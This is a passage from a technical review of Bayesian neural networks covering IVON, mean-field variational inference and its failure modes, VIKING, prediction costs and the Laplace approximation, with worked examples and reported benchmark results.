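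A later comparison on CIFAR-10 showed no improvement in predictions that might justify these drawbacks. A ResNet-20 trained with Bayes by Backprop had 91.09% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.053 after averaging 64 weight samples. The same network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 91.86% and 0.040 in a single run.

### IVON

That comparison comes from *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), which also provides the best reply to the objection that variational training takes too much computation. Its optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), maximises the same kind of objective with an update that closely resembles that of Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks.

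IVON also draws w = μ + σε and computes an ordinary gradient, but it uses the result to estimate curvature. With g now the gradient of the average loss, the estimate for each weight is

ĥ = g(w − μ)/σ² = gε/σ

Suppose the loss is quadratic, with slope 0.4 and second derivative 3 at the mean, and σ = 0.1. If ε = 1, the gradient is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and multiplying it by ε/σ gives an estimate of 7. If ε = −1, the gradient is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the estimate is −1. The two estimates average to 3, the true curvature, because the slope contributes 4 to one and −4 to the other, while the curvature contributes 3 to both. The method therefore needs no second derivatives and no extra backward pass.

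Single estimates are noisy and sometimes negative, so IVON keeps a slow running average h. In the GPT-2 experiments, each new estimate had a weight of only 0.00001. A correction term keeps h plus the weight decay λ positive. IVON then computes the spread directly:

σ = 1/√(n(h + λ))

This is the earlier formula with λ = 1/(nα²). The ImageNet experiment used 1,281,167 training images and a weight decay of 0.00005, so σ is about 0.004 at the starting value h = 0.05. A weight with no curvature would have σ = 0.125, the standard deviation of the prior.

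To update the mean, IVON adds weight decay to a running average of the gradient and divides the sum by h + λ, whereas Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. IVON stores h in place of that second average and computes σ from it, so it needs no extra vector in memory for the spread. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) shows that the two algorithms correspond almost line by line.

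Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. For the model with 773 million parameters, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. For the two smaller models, IVON's perplexity was lower than AdamW's by 0.2 and 0.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

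The paper describes the two optimisers' computing requirements as nearly identical, and its timings support this for small networks. A ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours to train with either optimiser, while an earlier variational method that squares the gradient of each example took 0.68. The overhead was larger for GPT-2, at 23% for the 125-million-parameter model (18.5 hours instead of 15.0) and 19% for the 355-million-parameter model (44.7 instead of 37.5). Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra sampling step and unoptimised code may explain the difference. Training a second network for an ensemble would add far more time.

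On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON also did better than one trained with AdamW, with 77.5% accuracy against 75.2% and a calibration error of 0.022 against 0.066. The IVON figures come from averaging the predictions of 64 weight samples. The paper also reports results for a single run with every weight at its mean.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Network runs per prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
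|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 75.16% | 0.066 | 1.018 |
| SGD | 1 | 76.63% | 0.038 | 0.917 |
| IVON, mean weights | 1 | 77.30% | 0.035 | 0.884 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 64 | 77.46% | 0.022 | 0.869 |

A single run gives most of the accuracy gain, so the gain reflects better optimisation more than averaging. The gain over SGD, a stronger baseline here than AdamW, is only 0.8 percentage points. Averaging mattered more for calibration on some smaller datasets. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had a calibration error of 0.152 at its mean weights and 0.021 after averaging, compared with 0.113 for SGD. But averaging raised the calibration error of a ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet from 0.020 to 0.060.

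Switching optimisers takes only a few lines of code, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) makes the switch for language-model adapters. The settings still need care. In a test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.71% when h started at 0.5, but 9.89% when it started at 0.001, no better than guessing among ten classes. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, and they used a different normalisation layer in their ImageNet network. A team with a standard ResNet may therefore have to change its architecture as well as its optimiser.

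### The cost of making predictions

A network trained with IVON can make a prediction from its mean weights in one run, but estimating epistemic uncertainty by sampling takes several runs with different weights. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues conclude in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) that the bottleneck for Bayesian networks has moved from training to prediction.

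Suppose a service makes a million predictions a day, and one run takes 10 milliseconds on a processor that costs $2 an hour. Suppose also that 5% of plausible networks would give a different answer from the rest. The last column of the table shows how often the samples would include none of that 5%.

| Weight samples | Network runs per day | Processor-hours per day | Cost per day | Chance of missing the 5% |
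|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2.8 | $5.56 | 95% |
| 10 | 10 million | 27.8 | $55.56 | 60% |
| 64 | 64 million | 177.8 | $355.56 | 4% |

Training the ResNet-50 took about 30 hours on eight processors, or 240 processor-hours, with every optimiser. At the assumed speed, predictions would use that much computation in 86 days with one sample each, but in less than a day and a half with 64. Running the samples in parallel gives an answer sooner but does not reduce the total computation. Averaged predictions can therefore require a lot of computation even when training does not, so claims about computational requirements should give figures for both.

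Averaging over only a few weight samples can give worse predictions than using the mean weights. In tests by Wieczorek and colleagues, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet had 77.2% accuracy at its mean weights, 76.4% with two samples and 76.9% with four. For GPT-2, Shen and colleagues found that averaging improved perplexity only with more than eight samples. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports 80.97% accuracy in one comparison for both the mean weights and an average of eight samples.

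Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes more samples than estimating aleatoric uncertainty. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, trained a network on digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, stayed stable as the number of samples changed, but many samples were needed to detect the clothing reliably from the mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

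An ensemble of five separately trained networks needs five training runs, but each prediction takes only five network runs, compared with 64 for IVON with 64 samples. The ensemble may therefore need less computation overall in a service that makes many predictions. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.57% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.198, against 92.71% and 0.219 for IVON. IVON was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.008 against 0.014.

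Some applications don't need an average over many samples. Blundell and colleagues trained an agent to decide which mushrooms to eat, drawing new weights to choose each action so that uncertainty led it to explore. Two samples per decision were enough for the agent to learn quickly, but they don't provide a reliable uncertainty score for each mushroom.

### Predictions in a single pass

Researchers have tried to avoid sampling by passing means and variances through the network. For a weight w and an input x that are independent, the product has mean μ_w μ_x and variance

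(σ_w² + μ_w²)σ_x² + σ_w² μ_x²

If the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25 and the input is exactly 3, the output has mean 6 and variance 2.25. If the input also has a variance of 1, the output variance rises to 6.5. A layer adds up such terms and passes the result to the next. Nonlinear functions need further approximations, and ignoring correlations between signals introduces errors that accumulate with depth.

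Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, made this work for vision transformers and GPT-2 by replacing each nonlinear function with a straight line near its mean input. Wieczorek and colleagues found that this improved calibration but did not make doubtful predictions easier to identify. Their own method uses more accurate formulas and fits a few scaling factors on held-out data. It takes two to three times as long as an ordinary prediction. At the upper end of the times measured for ResNet-50, the daily bill in the example would be about $16.

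The benefit depends on the model. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the share of cases a network could answer while keeping its error rate at 1%. A vision transformer on CIFAR-100 could answer 52.8% with its mean weights, 56.0% with four samples and 56.9% with the new method. The ResNet-50 could answer 23.7% with its mean weights and 23.8% with the new method, a difference within the margin of error. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted constant, reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 3.48% to 1.34% with almost no extra computation, while the new method reduced it to 1.40%.

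Single-pass prediction matters most on small devices. Klein, Selker and colleagues treated the signals inside the network as Gaussian and ran it on ARM processors, which are common in phones and embedded systems. For small batches, it was up to 3,900 times faster than sampling. Much of that speedup probably comes from code tuned for the processor, since avoiding repeated runs would explain all of it only if the baseline drew thousands of samples. The network detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the sampled version. The method needs an extra fine-tuning stage and operations that standard libraries lack. Klein found that an ensemble of output layers on one shared network was faster still, but it ignores uncertainty about the shared weights.

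### Fewer parameters and larger networks

Recent work also reduces the number of parameters learned in variational training. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learn distributions over their entries. A 256 by 512 weight matrix normally requires 262,144 parameters, a mean and a spread for each weight. With 16 columns in each thin matrix, the total is 24,576. Weights that share a factor also vary together, unlike weights with independent Gaussian distributions.

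On a sentiment task, their transformer had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 19.8 million for Bayes by Backprop and 49.6 million for an ensemble of five. It trained in 8.2 minutes, while Bayes by Backprop took 23.1 and the ensemble took 64.7. In a controlled test, however, an epoch took 5.88 seconds, compared with 6.45 for Bayes by Backprop, so using fewer parameters saved much more memory than time.

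The low-rank network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.527, which was better than the 0.552 of Bayes by Backprop but worse than the 0.490 of an ordinary network and the 0.434 of the ensemble. It detected unfamiliar patients in a hospital dataset better than the ensemble did, with an AUROC of 0.802 against 0.738. The comparison gives the ordinary network an AUROC of 0.5 because a single network has no disagreement to measure, so it omits the standard baseline, which uses the highest class probability.

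Kim instead trains q to match the gradient of the log posterior with respect to the weights. This gradient, known as the score, does not depend on p(D). The algorithm samples weights, computes their score on a batch, and updates q several times without running the network again. On the 305-million-weight transformer, it used close to the same amount of memory as ordinary training (2.30 GB), but each step took more than twice as long (0.432 seconds).

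The transformer's calibration error on pet photographs fell from 0.060 with standard variational inference to 0.036 with score matching. Both methods used a single Gaussian, which has only one peak, so the improvement cannot be explained by Kim's argument that score matching can avoid the standard objective's tendency to cover only one peak of the posterior. The experiments do not show that the method can train such a network from scratch, because they started from pretrained weights. Without calibration figures for the ordinary network, which Kim does not give, it is unclear whether the extra training time improved on the original model's uncertainty estimates.

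Gradient noise remains a problem even for IVON. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) added a noise-reduction step when training the 125-million-parameter GPT-2. Perplexity improved, but training was no faster because of the extra gradient computations, and tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same amount of computation.

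## What the independence assumption does to variational uncertainty

IVON brings variational training close to the speed of ordinary training, but like Bayes by Backprop, it treats every weight as independent of the others. In the exact posterior, weights are usually correlated, because the data often determine a combination of weights without determining each one. A model with only two weights shows that ignoring these correlations can make predictions overconfident or underconfident, depending on the input, though researchers usually describe the effect as overconfidence.

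### A model with two weights

Take the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with noise variance 1 and an independent Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight. The training set has five inputs at (1, 1) and five at (−1, −1). Every observation depends on the weights only through their sum, w₁ + w₂, so the data determine the sum well but leave the difference as uncertain as it was under the prior.

The posterior of this model is exactly Gaussian. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is [[11, 10], [10, 11]]. Inverting it gives the covariance

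Σ = (1/21) [[11, −10], [−10, 11]]

Each weight has variance 11/21 ≈ 0.524, and the correlation between the weights is −0.91. Excluding noise, the predictive variance at an input x is xᵀΣx.

The mean-field approximation has the correct means, but its covariance matrix must be diagonal. Minimising the KL divergence gives each weight a variance equal to the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the precision matrix, or 1/11 ≈ 0.091. This is the variance each weight would have if the other were known.

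| Input | Prior variance | Exact predictive variance | Mean-field predictive variance | Mean-field divided by exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in the training data | 2 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/11 = 0.182 | 21/11 = 1.91 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 2 | 2/11 = 0.182 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

At (1, 1), errors in the two weights mostly cancel because the weights are negatively correlated. The mean-field approximation ignores this correlation, so its predictive variance is too large even though its variance for each weight is too small. At (1, −1), the errors add up. The exact variance there is still that of the prior, but the mean-field variance is one eleventh of that. Because the mean-field variance is the same at both inputs, it can't be used here to detect that (1, −1) is unfamiliar.

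### The general result for linear regression

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this pattern is general in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a prior that gives every weight the same variance. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. With P weights, n inputs, noise variance s² and prior variance α², the average for either covariance matrix S is

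(s²/n) (P − tr(S)/α²)

where tr(S) is the sum of the weights' variances. In the example this gives (2 − 22/21)/10 = 0.095 for the exact posterior and (2 − 2/11)/10 = 0.182 for the approximation. The mean-field sum is never larger than the exact one, so the overestimate at the training inputs follows directly from underestimating the variances of the weights. The usual description is still right for inputs that are equally likely to lie in any direction. There the average predictive variance is tr(S) itself, which is 1.048 for the exact posterior and 0.182 for the approximation.

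The paper also compares the two variances along the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance, the directions in which uncertainty is uncorrelated. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages to one over these directions, as 21/11 and 1/11 do. If the approximation is overconfident in many directions, it must therefore be underconfident in others, including the one in which the training inputs vary most.

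The overestimate grows with the number of weights. Suppose the data provide the same information about a single direction, now spread evenly over P weights. At an input of length 1 in that direction, the exact variance is 1/21 = 0.048 and the mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 20/P), which is 0.091 for two weights and 0.981 for 1,024, almost the prior value of 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance converges to the prior variance as P goes to infinity. Their proof keeps the exact variance in the data direction fixed as P grows, which requires shrinking each coordinate so that the inputs stay the same length.

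### Why cooling helps

In this linear model, a temperature T multiplies every variance by T and doesn't change the means. Setting T = 11/21 ≈ 0.52 in the two-weight example lowers the mean-field variance at (1, 1) to the exact value. Cooling can therefore improve predictions on familiar inputs even when the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no data augmentation. This could explain why Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin found that cooling clearly improved mean-field inference. It can't explain cold posterior effects in samplers that don't assume independence.

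At (1, −1), the same temperature makes the variance 21 times too small instead of 11 times, and correcting it there would take T = 11. Odgers and colleagues found this conflict in real regression datasets, using models with 500 fixed basis functions, whose exact posterior they could compute. The best temperature was below 1 for ordinary test inputs, but it was always higher for out-of-distribution inputs and often above 1. A developer who tunes T on familiar validation data will miss this problem. Changing T also leaves the ranking of inputs by variance unchanged, because it multiplies every variance by the same number.

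There is much less evidence for deep networks. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks of depth two, with widths of 16 and 512, on a one-dimensional sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much wider intervals in the regions with data. Odgers and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and they expect the linear result to hold for deep networks because the loss of a deep network curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest.

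*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that IVON gave nearly the same variance to every weight of a network trained on CIFAR-10. This would follow from the linear result if a few informative directions were each spread over many weights. Another possible cause is IVON's slow running average, which can keep the curvature estimates close to their starting value.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters

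Predictions can also be overconfident in a gap between two groups of training inputs. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves this for fully connected regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the predictive variance at certain points between two inputs cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those inputs. For example, if the variance is 0.01 at an input in each group, the variance at such a point between them is at most 0.02, however wide the gap.

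The theorem covers line segments that pass through the origin or cross a coordinate plane at right angles. It applies at points closer to the origin, or to that plane, than both endpoints are. In experiments, segments between random points behaved similarly.

The limit comes mostly from the output layer. For given first-layer weights, each hidden unit adds to the output variance its squared activation times the variance of its output weight. Each contribution is a convex function of the input, and so is their sum, so between two points the sum can't exceed the larger of its values at those points. If the output weights were correlated, their contributions could cancel at the clusters but not in the gap. The proof bounds the variance from the first layer separately. The limit holds for every choice of means and variances, so a better optimiser or prior can't remove it. Monte Carlo dropout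 has an even tighter limit if it never drops inputs, because the total variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

Exact inference does not have this problem. On a dataset with two clusters, Foong and colleagues compared mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process agreed closely, and both were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than at the data, whereas the mean-field network was equally confident in both places.

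### Whether depth solves the problem

A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent weights can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance.

The two-weight example shows how an extra layer can help. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, with first-layer weights fixed at 1 or −1. If the two output weights are independent, with variances 1/42 and 1/2, the predictive variance is 4/42 ≈ 0.095 at (1, 1) and 4/2 = 2 at (1, −1), which are the exact values.

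In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) defend the mean-field approximation on the grounds that predictions depend on the function the weights produce together, and multiplying layers of independent weights gives correlated results. They prove that in linear networks with at least three layers of weights, any two entries of the combined weight matrix can be correlated. A weaker version holds near a given input for piecewise-linear activations such as the leaky ReLU, which does not cut signals to zero. They also prove that a regression network with independent weights and two hidden layers can match the true predictive distribution as closely as desired if the second layer is wide enough.

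Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that none of these proofs shows that training will find such a solution. In the example, the four first-layer weights must stay close to 1 or −1. Giving each a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 9.2 to the KL penalty under a prior variance of 1. In the original one-layer model, the independence assumption lowers the evidence lower bound by only 0.88. The comparison is rough because the two models have different priors over functions, but it suggests the objective may favour the worse approximation.

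Foong and colleagues tested this by starting deep networks from weight distributions that gave high predictive uncertainty in the gap. Training on the evidence lower bound removed that uncertainty. Networks of various depths showed the same two errors as the linear example: the predictive standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them.

Farquhar and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights, then fitted Gaussians with and without correlations to one peak of each posterior. The Gaussian without correlations fit much worse for shallow networks, but the difference nearly disappeared for deeper ones.

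The ImageNet comparison in *Liberty or Depth* is less clear. One method it tests is SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited during training. On a ResNet-152, SWAG with independent weights was slightly more accurate than SWAG with correlated weights (80.0% against 79.1%), but its calibration error was about twice as high (0.057 against 0.028). In a comparison of two other methods on a ResNet-18, the one with independent weights was better calibrated. None of these tests measures uncertainty in a gap in the training data. A follow-up, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), found that a three-layer mean-field network showed significant uncertainty in such a gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

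Active learning, in which a model chooses the examples to label next, is a practical test of its uncertainty estimates. Foong and colleagues used a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 features. They started with five labelled points and added the point with the highest predictive variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, where always predicting zero would score about 1.

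| Model and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact infinite-width model, by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exact infinite-width model, at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field network, by uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field network, at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With exact inference, choosing points by uncertainty cut the error by about a factor of three. With the mean-field network with one hidden layer, the error was six times as large as with random choice, because the network kept selecting points far from the origin and selected none from whole clusters near it. Adding layers narrowed this gap, but even with four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random.

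### Wide networks that ignore the data

The harm from making a network wider can outweigh the benefit of making it deeper. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that as width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the training data. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a)), such as tanh. The exact posterior of these networks does depend on the data.

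The proof starts from the fact that the best approximation must have at least as high an evidence lower bound as the prior, whose KL penalty is zero. A finite dataset can improve the expected log-likelihood only by a finite amount, so the penalty has a ceiling that does not depend on width. For one hidden layer with M units and d input features, the mean prediction can differ from the prior's by at most

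(2/3) √((1 + ‖x‖²/d)/M) · KL(q‖p)

For a penalty of 10 and an input with ‖x‖²/d = 1, this bound is 0.94 with 100 units and 0.094 with 10,000. Coker and colleagues note that their bounds are usually too loose to apply at ordinary widths, but in practice the effect appeared at smaller widths than the bounds imply. With two training labels, −1 and +1, the mean predictions were within about 0.01 of the prior's once the network had more than 1,000 units.

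The theorem assumes an odd activation function, which ReLU is not, and the paper constructs a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not return to the prior. On the other datasets tested, ReLU networks still fitted the data worse as they got wider. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks or transformers. For classification with a logistic likelihood, it shows only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge to the prior's, still assuming an odd activation.

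*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) found that in wide two-layer networks, the data term and the KL penalty balance only if the penalty is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to neurons. This gives a reason for the common practice of reducing the penalty, but the resulting distribution no longer approximates the ordinary posterior.

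Excessive regularisation can also switch off part of a network. *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) describes mean-field approximations in which the distributions of many output weights become tightly concentrated around zero. The hidden units behind those weights then have no effect, so the distributions of their incoming weights can return to the prior without worsening the fit. With little data, the exact posterior would be wide for those output weights.

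### Many weight settings for one function

Many weight settings of a neural network compute the same function, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, does not change the output. A layer of 10 units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and each can have its own peak in the posterior. Ordinary training needs to find only one of these peaks, but covering several with a Gaussian causes problems.

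*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two. When the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fitted Gaussian lay halfway between them and was wider than either. In a network, weights halfway between two orderings of the same hidden units may compute a different function that fits the data worse. The paper also proves that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer. Averaging the approximation over the orderings gave better predictions than the standard mean-field method.

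Equivalent weight settings can also form a continuous curve. In the network f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x), the weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (6, 1) all give 6x for positive x. Independent distributions wide enough to include all three also include (6, 6), which gives 36x. Narrower distributions avoid this but leave out most of the equivalent settings.

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, show how this pushes the approximation towards the prior. They compare a mean-field distribution with one that fits the data equally well but averages over all equivalent weight settings. The mean-field distribution has a lower evidence lower bound, by an amount equal to the KL divergence between the two. This gap disappears if both distributions return to the prior, so the objective favours solutions that learn less from the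 data. The two-weight model has the same kind of equivalence, since adding a number to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ changes no prediction at the training inputs.

### VIKING

VIKING tries to solve this problem by learning one variance for weight changes that affect the fit and another for those that don't. Building on the analysis of equivalent weight settings in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), it divides the possible changes around the current weights into two perpendicular spaces, the kernel and the image. Small changes in the kernel leave the loss on every training example the same, while changes in the image alter it.

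In the two-weight example, the kernel is the direction (1, −1) and the image is (1, 1). A variance of 1 along the kernel and 1/21 along the image reproduces the exact posterior. In a real network the posterior has a different width in each direction, so two variances summarize it only crudely. They do, however, allow correlations between all the weights.

To sample a set of weights, VIKING generates a random number for each weight and projects this vector onto the kernel. It multiplies the projection and the remainder each by its own standard deviation, then adds both to the mean weights. The projection matrix would have one row and one column per weight, so the algorithm never stores it. Instead, it processes the data in batches and computes each projection with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations.

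Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with IVON, ordinary training and a deep ensemble of five. The cells give accuracy, then negative log-likelihood.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | IVON | VIKING | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6%, 0.070 | 98.9%, 0.043 | 99.1%, 0.055 | 99.2%, 0.078 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 88.3%, 0.410 | 89.7%, 0.335 | 90.0%, 0.332 | 91.0%, 0.670 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.7%, 0.201 | 94.3%, 0.302 | 96.0%, 0.177 | 96.5%, 0.231 |
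| CIFAR-10 | 82.4%, 0.536 | 83.5%, 0.817 | 87.7%, 0.407 | 91.9%, 0.486 |

VIKING improved on the ordinary network throughout, but the ensemble was the most accurate on all four datasets. The paper reports better calibration for VIKING than for the ensemble on three of them, but its calibration figures cannot be the standard expected calibration error. On MNIST, the ordinary network had 98.6% accuracy and 99.6% mean confidence, so its expected calibration error could be at most 0.018, yet the paper reports 0.247.

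The ensemble's likelihoods are also puzzling. On Fashion MNIST its negative log-likelihood was 0.670, worse than the single network's 0.410. Averaging probabilities can't give a worse value than the members' average, so the members must have done worse on average than the single network in the table. The CIFAR-10 baselines are weak too, since an ordinary ResNet-20 reached 91.86% accuracy in the IVON experiments.

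The out-of-distribution results are more relevant to epistemic uncertainty, because VIKING and IVON were scored by the variance of the class probabilities across sampled networks. VIKING's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images was 0.805, compared with 0.714 for IVON and 0.778 for the ordinary network. On a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, VIKING was more accurate than IVON (88.7% against 87.6%) but had a slightly higher reported calibration error.

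The projections make training slower. Ordinary training needs one backward pass per update, while VIKING needs one for each conjugate-gradient iteration on each weight sample. The experiments used ten iterations and one sample, so each update took roughly ten times as many backward passes. Starting from an ordinarily trained network shortens training, though it can get stuck if that network has fully converged. Tuning only the two variances of a finished network also worked, but less well than continuing to train the weights.

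VIKING still requires adjusting the objective. Fadel and colleagues found that the KL penalty often dominated training, so they multiplied it by a constant between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, which they chose by grid search for the main image datasets. As with a tuned temperature, the width of the resulting distribution depends partly on that constant.

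## Fitting a Laplace approximation to a trained network

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way, whereas variational methods usually change the training itself. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argue that misconceptions about how much computation it needs and how well it works had kept it from wider use. They released a software library that fits it in a few lines of code.

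### From trained weights to a Gaussian

Let E(w) = −ln p(D|w) − ln p(w) be the training loss summed over all examples, including weight decay. The posterior is proportional to exp(−E(w)). Near the MAP estimate w*, a second-order expansion gives

E(w) ≈ E(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the Hessian of E. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The exponential of minus this quadratic is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹.

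The Hessian is the curvature of the data loss plus the prior precision, 1/α², on the diagonal. As in variational inference, a combination of weights that the data leave open keeps the variance of the prior. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the result is the exact posterior. For a network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network as usual, or take one that somebody else has trained.
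2. Choose which weights to treat as uncertain: all of them, or a subset such as the last layer.
3. Go through the training data to compute an approximation to the Hessian.
4. Choose the prior precision, add it and invert the matrix.
5. Predict, either by sampling weights from the Gaussian or by replacing the network with a linear approximation around w*.

Training code often minimises the average loss instead of the sum. A user who takes the Hessian of that average without multiplying by the number of examples n gets variances n times too large.

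### The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix

A Gaussian needs positive curvature in every direction, which the Hessian of a network often lacks. Take the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 10 for each weight. Up to a constant, the loss is

E(w) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + 0.05(w₁² + w₂²)

The training loss has a minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 0.949, where the network outputs 0.9. If training stops early, at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the Hessian is [[0.35, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.35]], with eigenvalues 0.85 and −0.15. Inverting it to get the Laplace covariance would give a negative variance in one direction.

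The curvature of the data loss has two sources. The loss curves as the output changes, and the output itself curves as the weights change. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. For a network with one output, the Hessian of the data loss is

Σ J(x_i)ᵀ Λ_i J(x_i) + Σ r_i ∇²f(x_i)

where r_i and Λ_i are the first and second derivatives of the loss on example i with respect to the output. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first sum. The usual losses never curve downwards as a function of the output, so this sum has no negative eigenvalues, and adding the prior precision makes all of them positive. In the example it gives [[0.35, 0.25], [0.25, 0.35]], with eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.1. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, point out that this guarantees a valid covariance at any weights,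 which is useful because training rarely reaches an exact minimum.

The dropped sum is small when the network fits the training data closely, because every r_i is then near zero. However, a close fit also shrinks the term that is kept. For two classes, Λ_i is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that is nearly certain of every training label therefore has little data curvature by this measure, and its Laplace approximation is nearly as wide as the prior.

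For common likelihoods, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the training labels instead. Daxberger and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher tended to detect out-of-distribution inputs better, while the Gauss–Newton matrix tended to do better on test data from the training distribution.

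### Storing the matrix

The Gauss–Newton matrix has one row and one column for each weight. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, of which 2,048 × 1,000 connect its last hidden layer to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the storage at 4 bytes per entry and leaves out the last layer's 1,000 bias terms.

| Curvature stored for ResNet-50 | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, all weights | 25.6 million squared | 2.6 petabytes |
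| Diagonal only, all weights | 25.6 million | 102 megabytes |
| Full matrix, last layer | 2.048 million squared | 17 terabytes |
| Kronecker-factored, last layer | 2,048² + 1,000² | 21 megabytes |

The diagonal takes as much space as the network itself, but it discards every correlation between weights. The Kronecker-factored approximation keeps correlations within each layer and ignores those between layers. Because the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, the method stores two matrices, one of average products between inputs and one of average products between output gradients. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, approximates the full matrix for the layer. This assumes that the inputs and output gradients are independent.

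Adding the prior can introduce another error. A common shortcut adds the square root of the prior precision to each factor. If the factors were the single numbers 4 and 9 and the prior precision were 1, the shortcut would give (4 + 1)(9 + 1) = 50 instead of 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. Software can add the prior exactly by decomposing the factors into their eigenvectors.

ResNet-50 has an unusually large output layer. A network with 64 features and one output has only 65 last-layer parameters, including the bias, so its full last-layer matrix has 4,225 entries. Daxberger and colleagues used a full last-layer matrix for four of the five real-world datasets they tested.

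### Tuning the prior after training

The prior precision used for the Gaussian need not match the weight decay used in training, and users usually tune it afterwards. One option is to maximise the likelihood of a validation set. Another is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which the Laplace approximation estimates as
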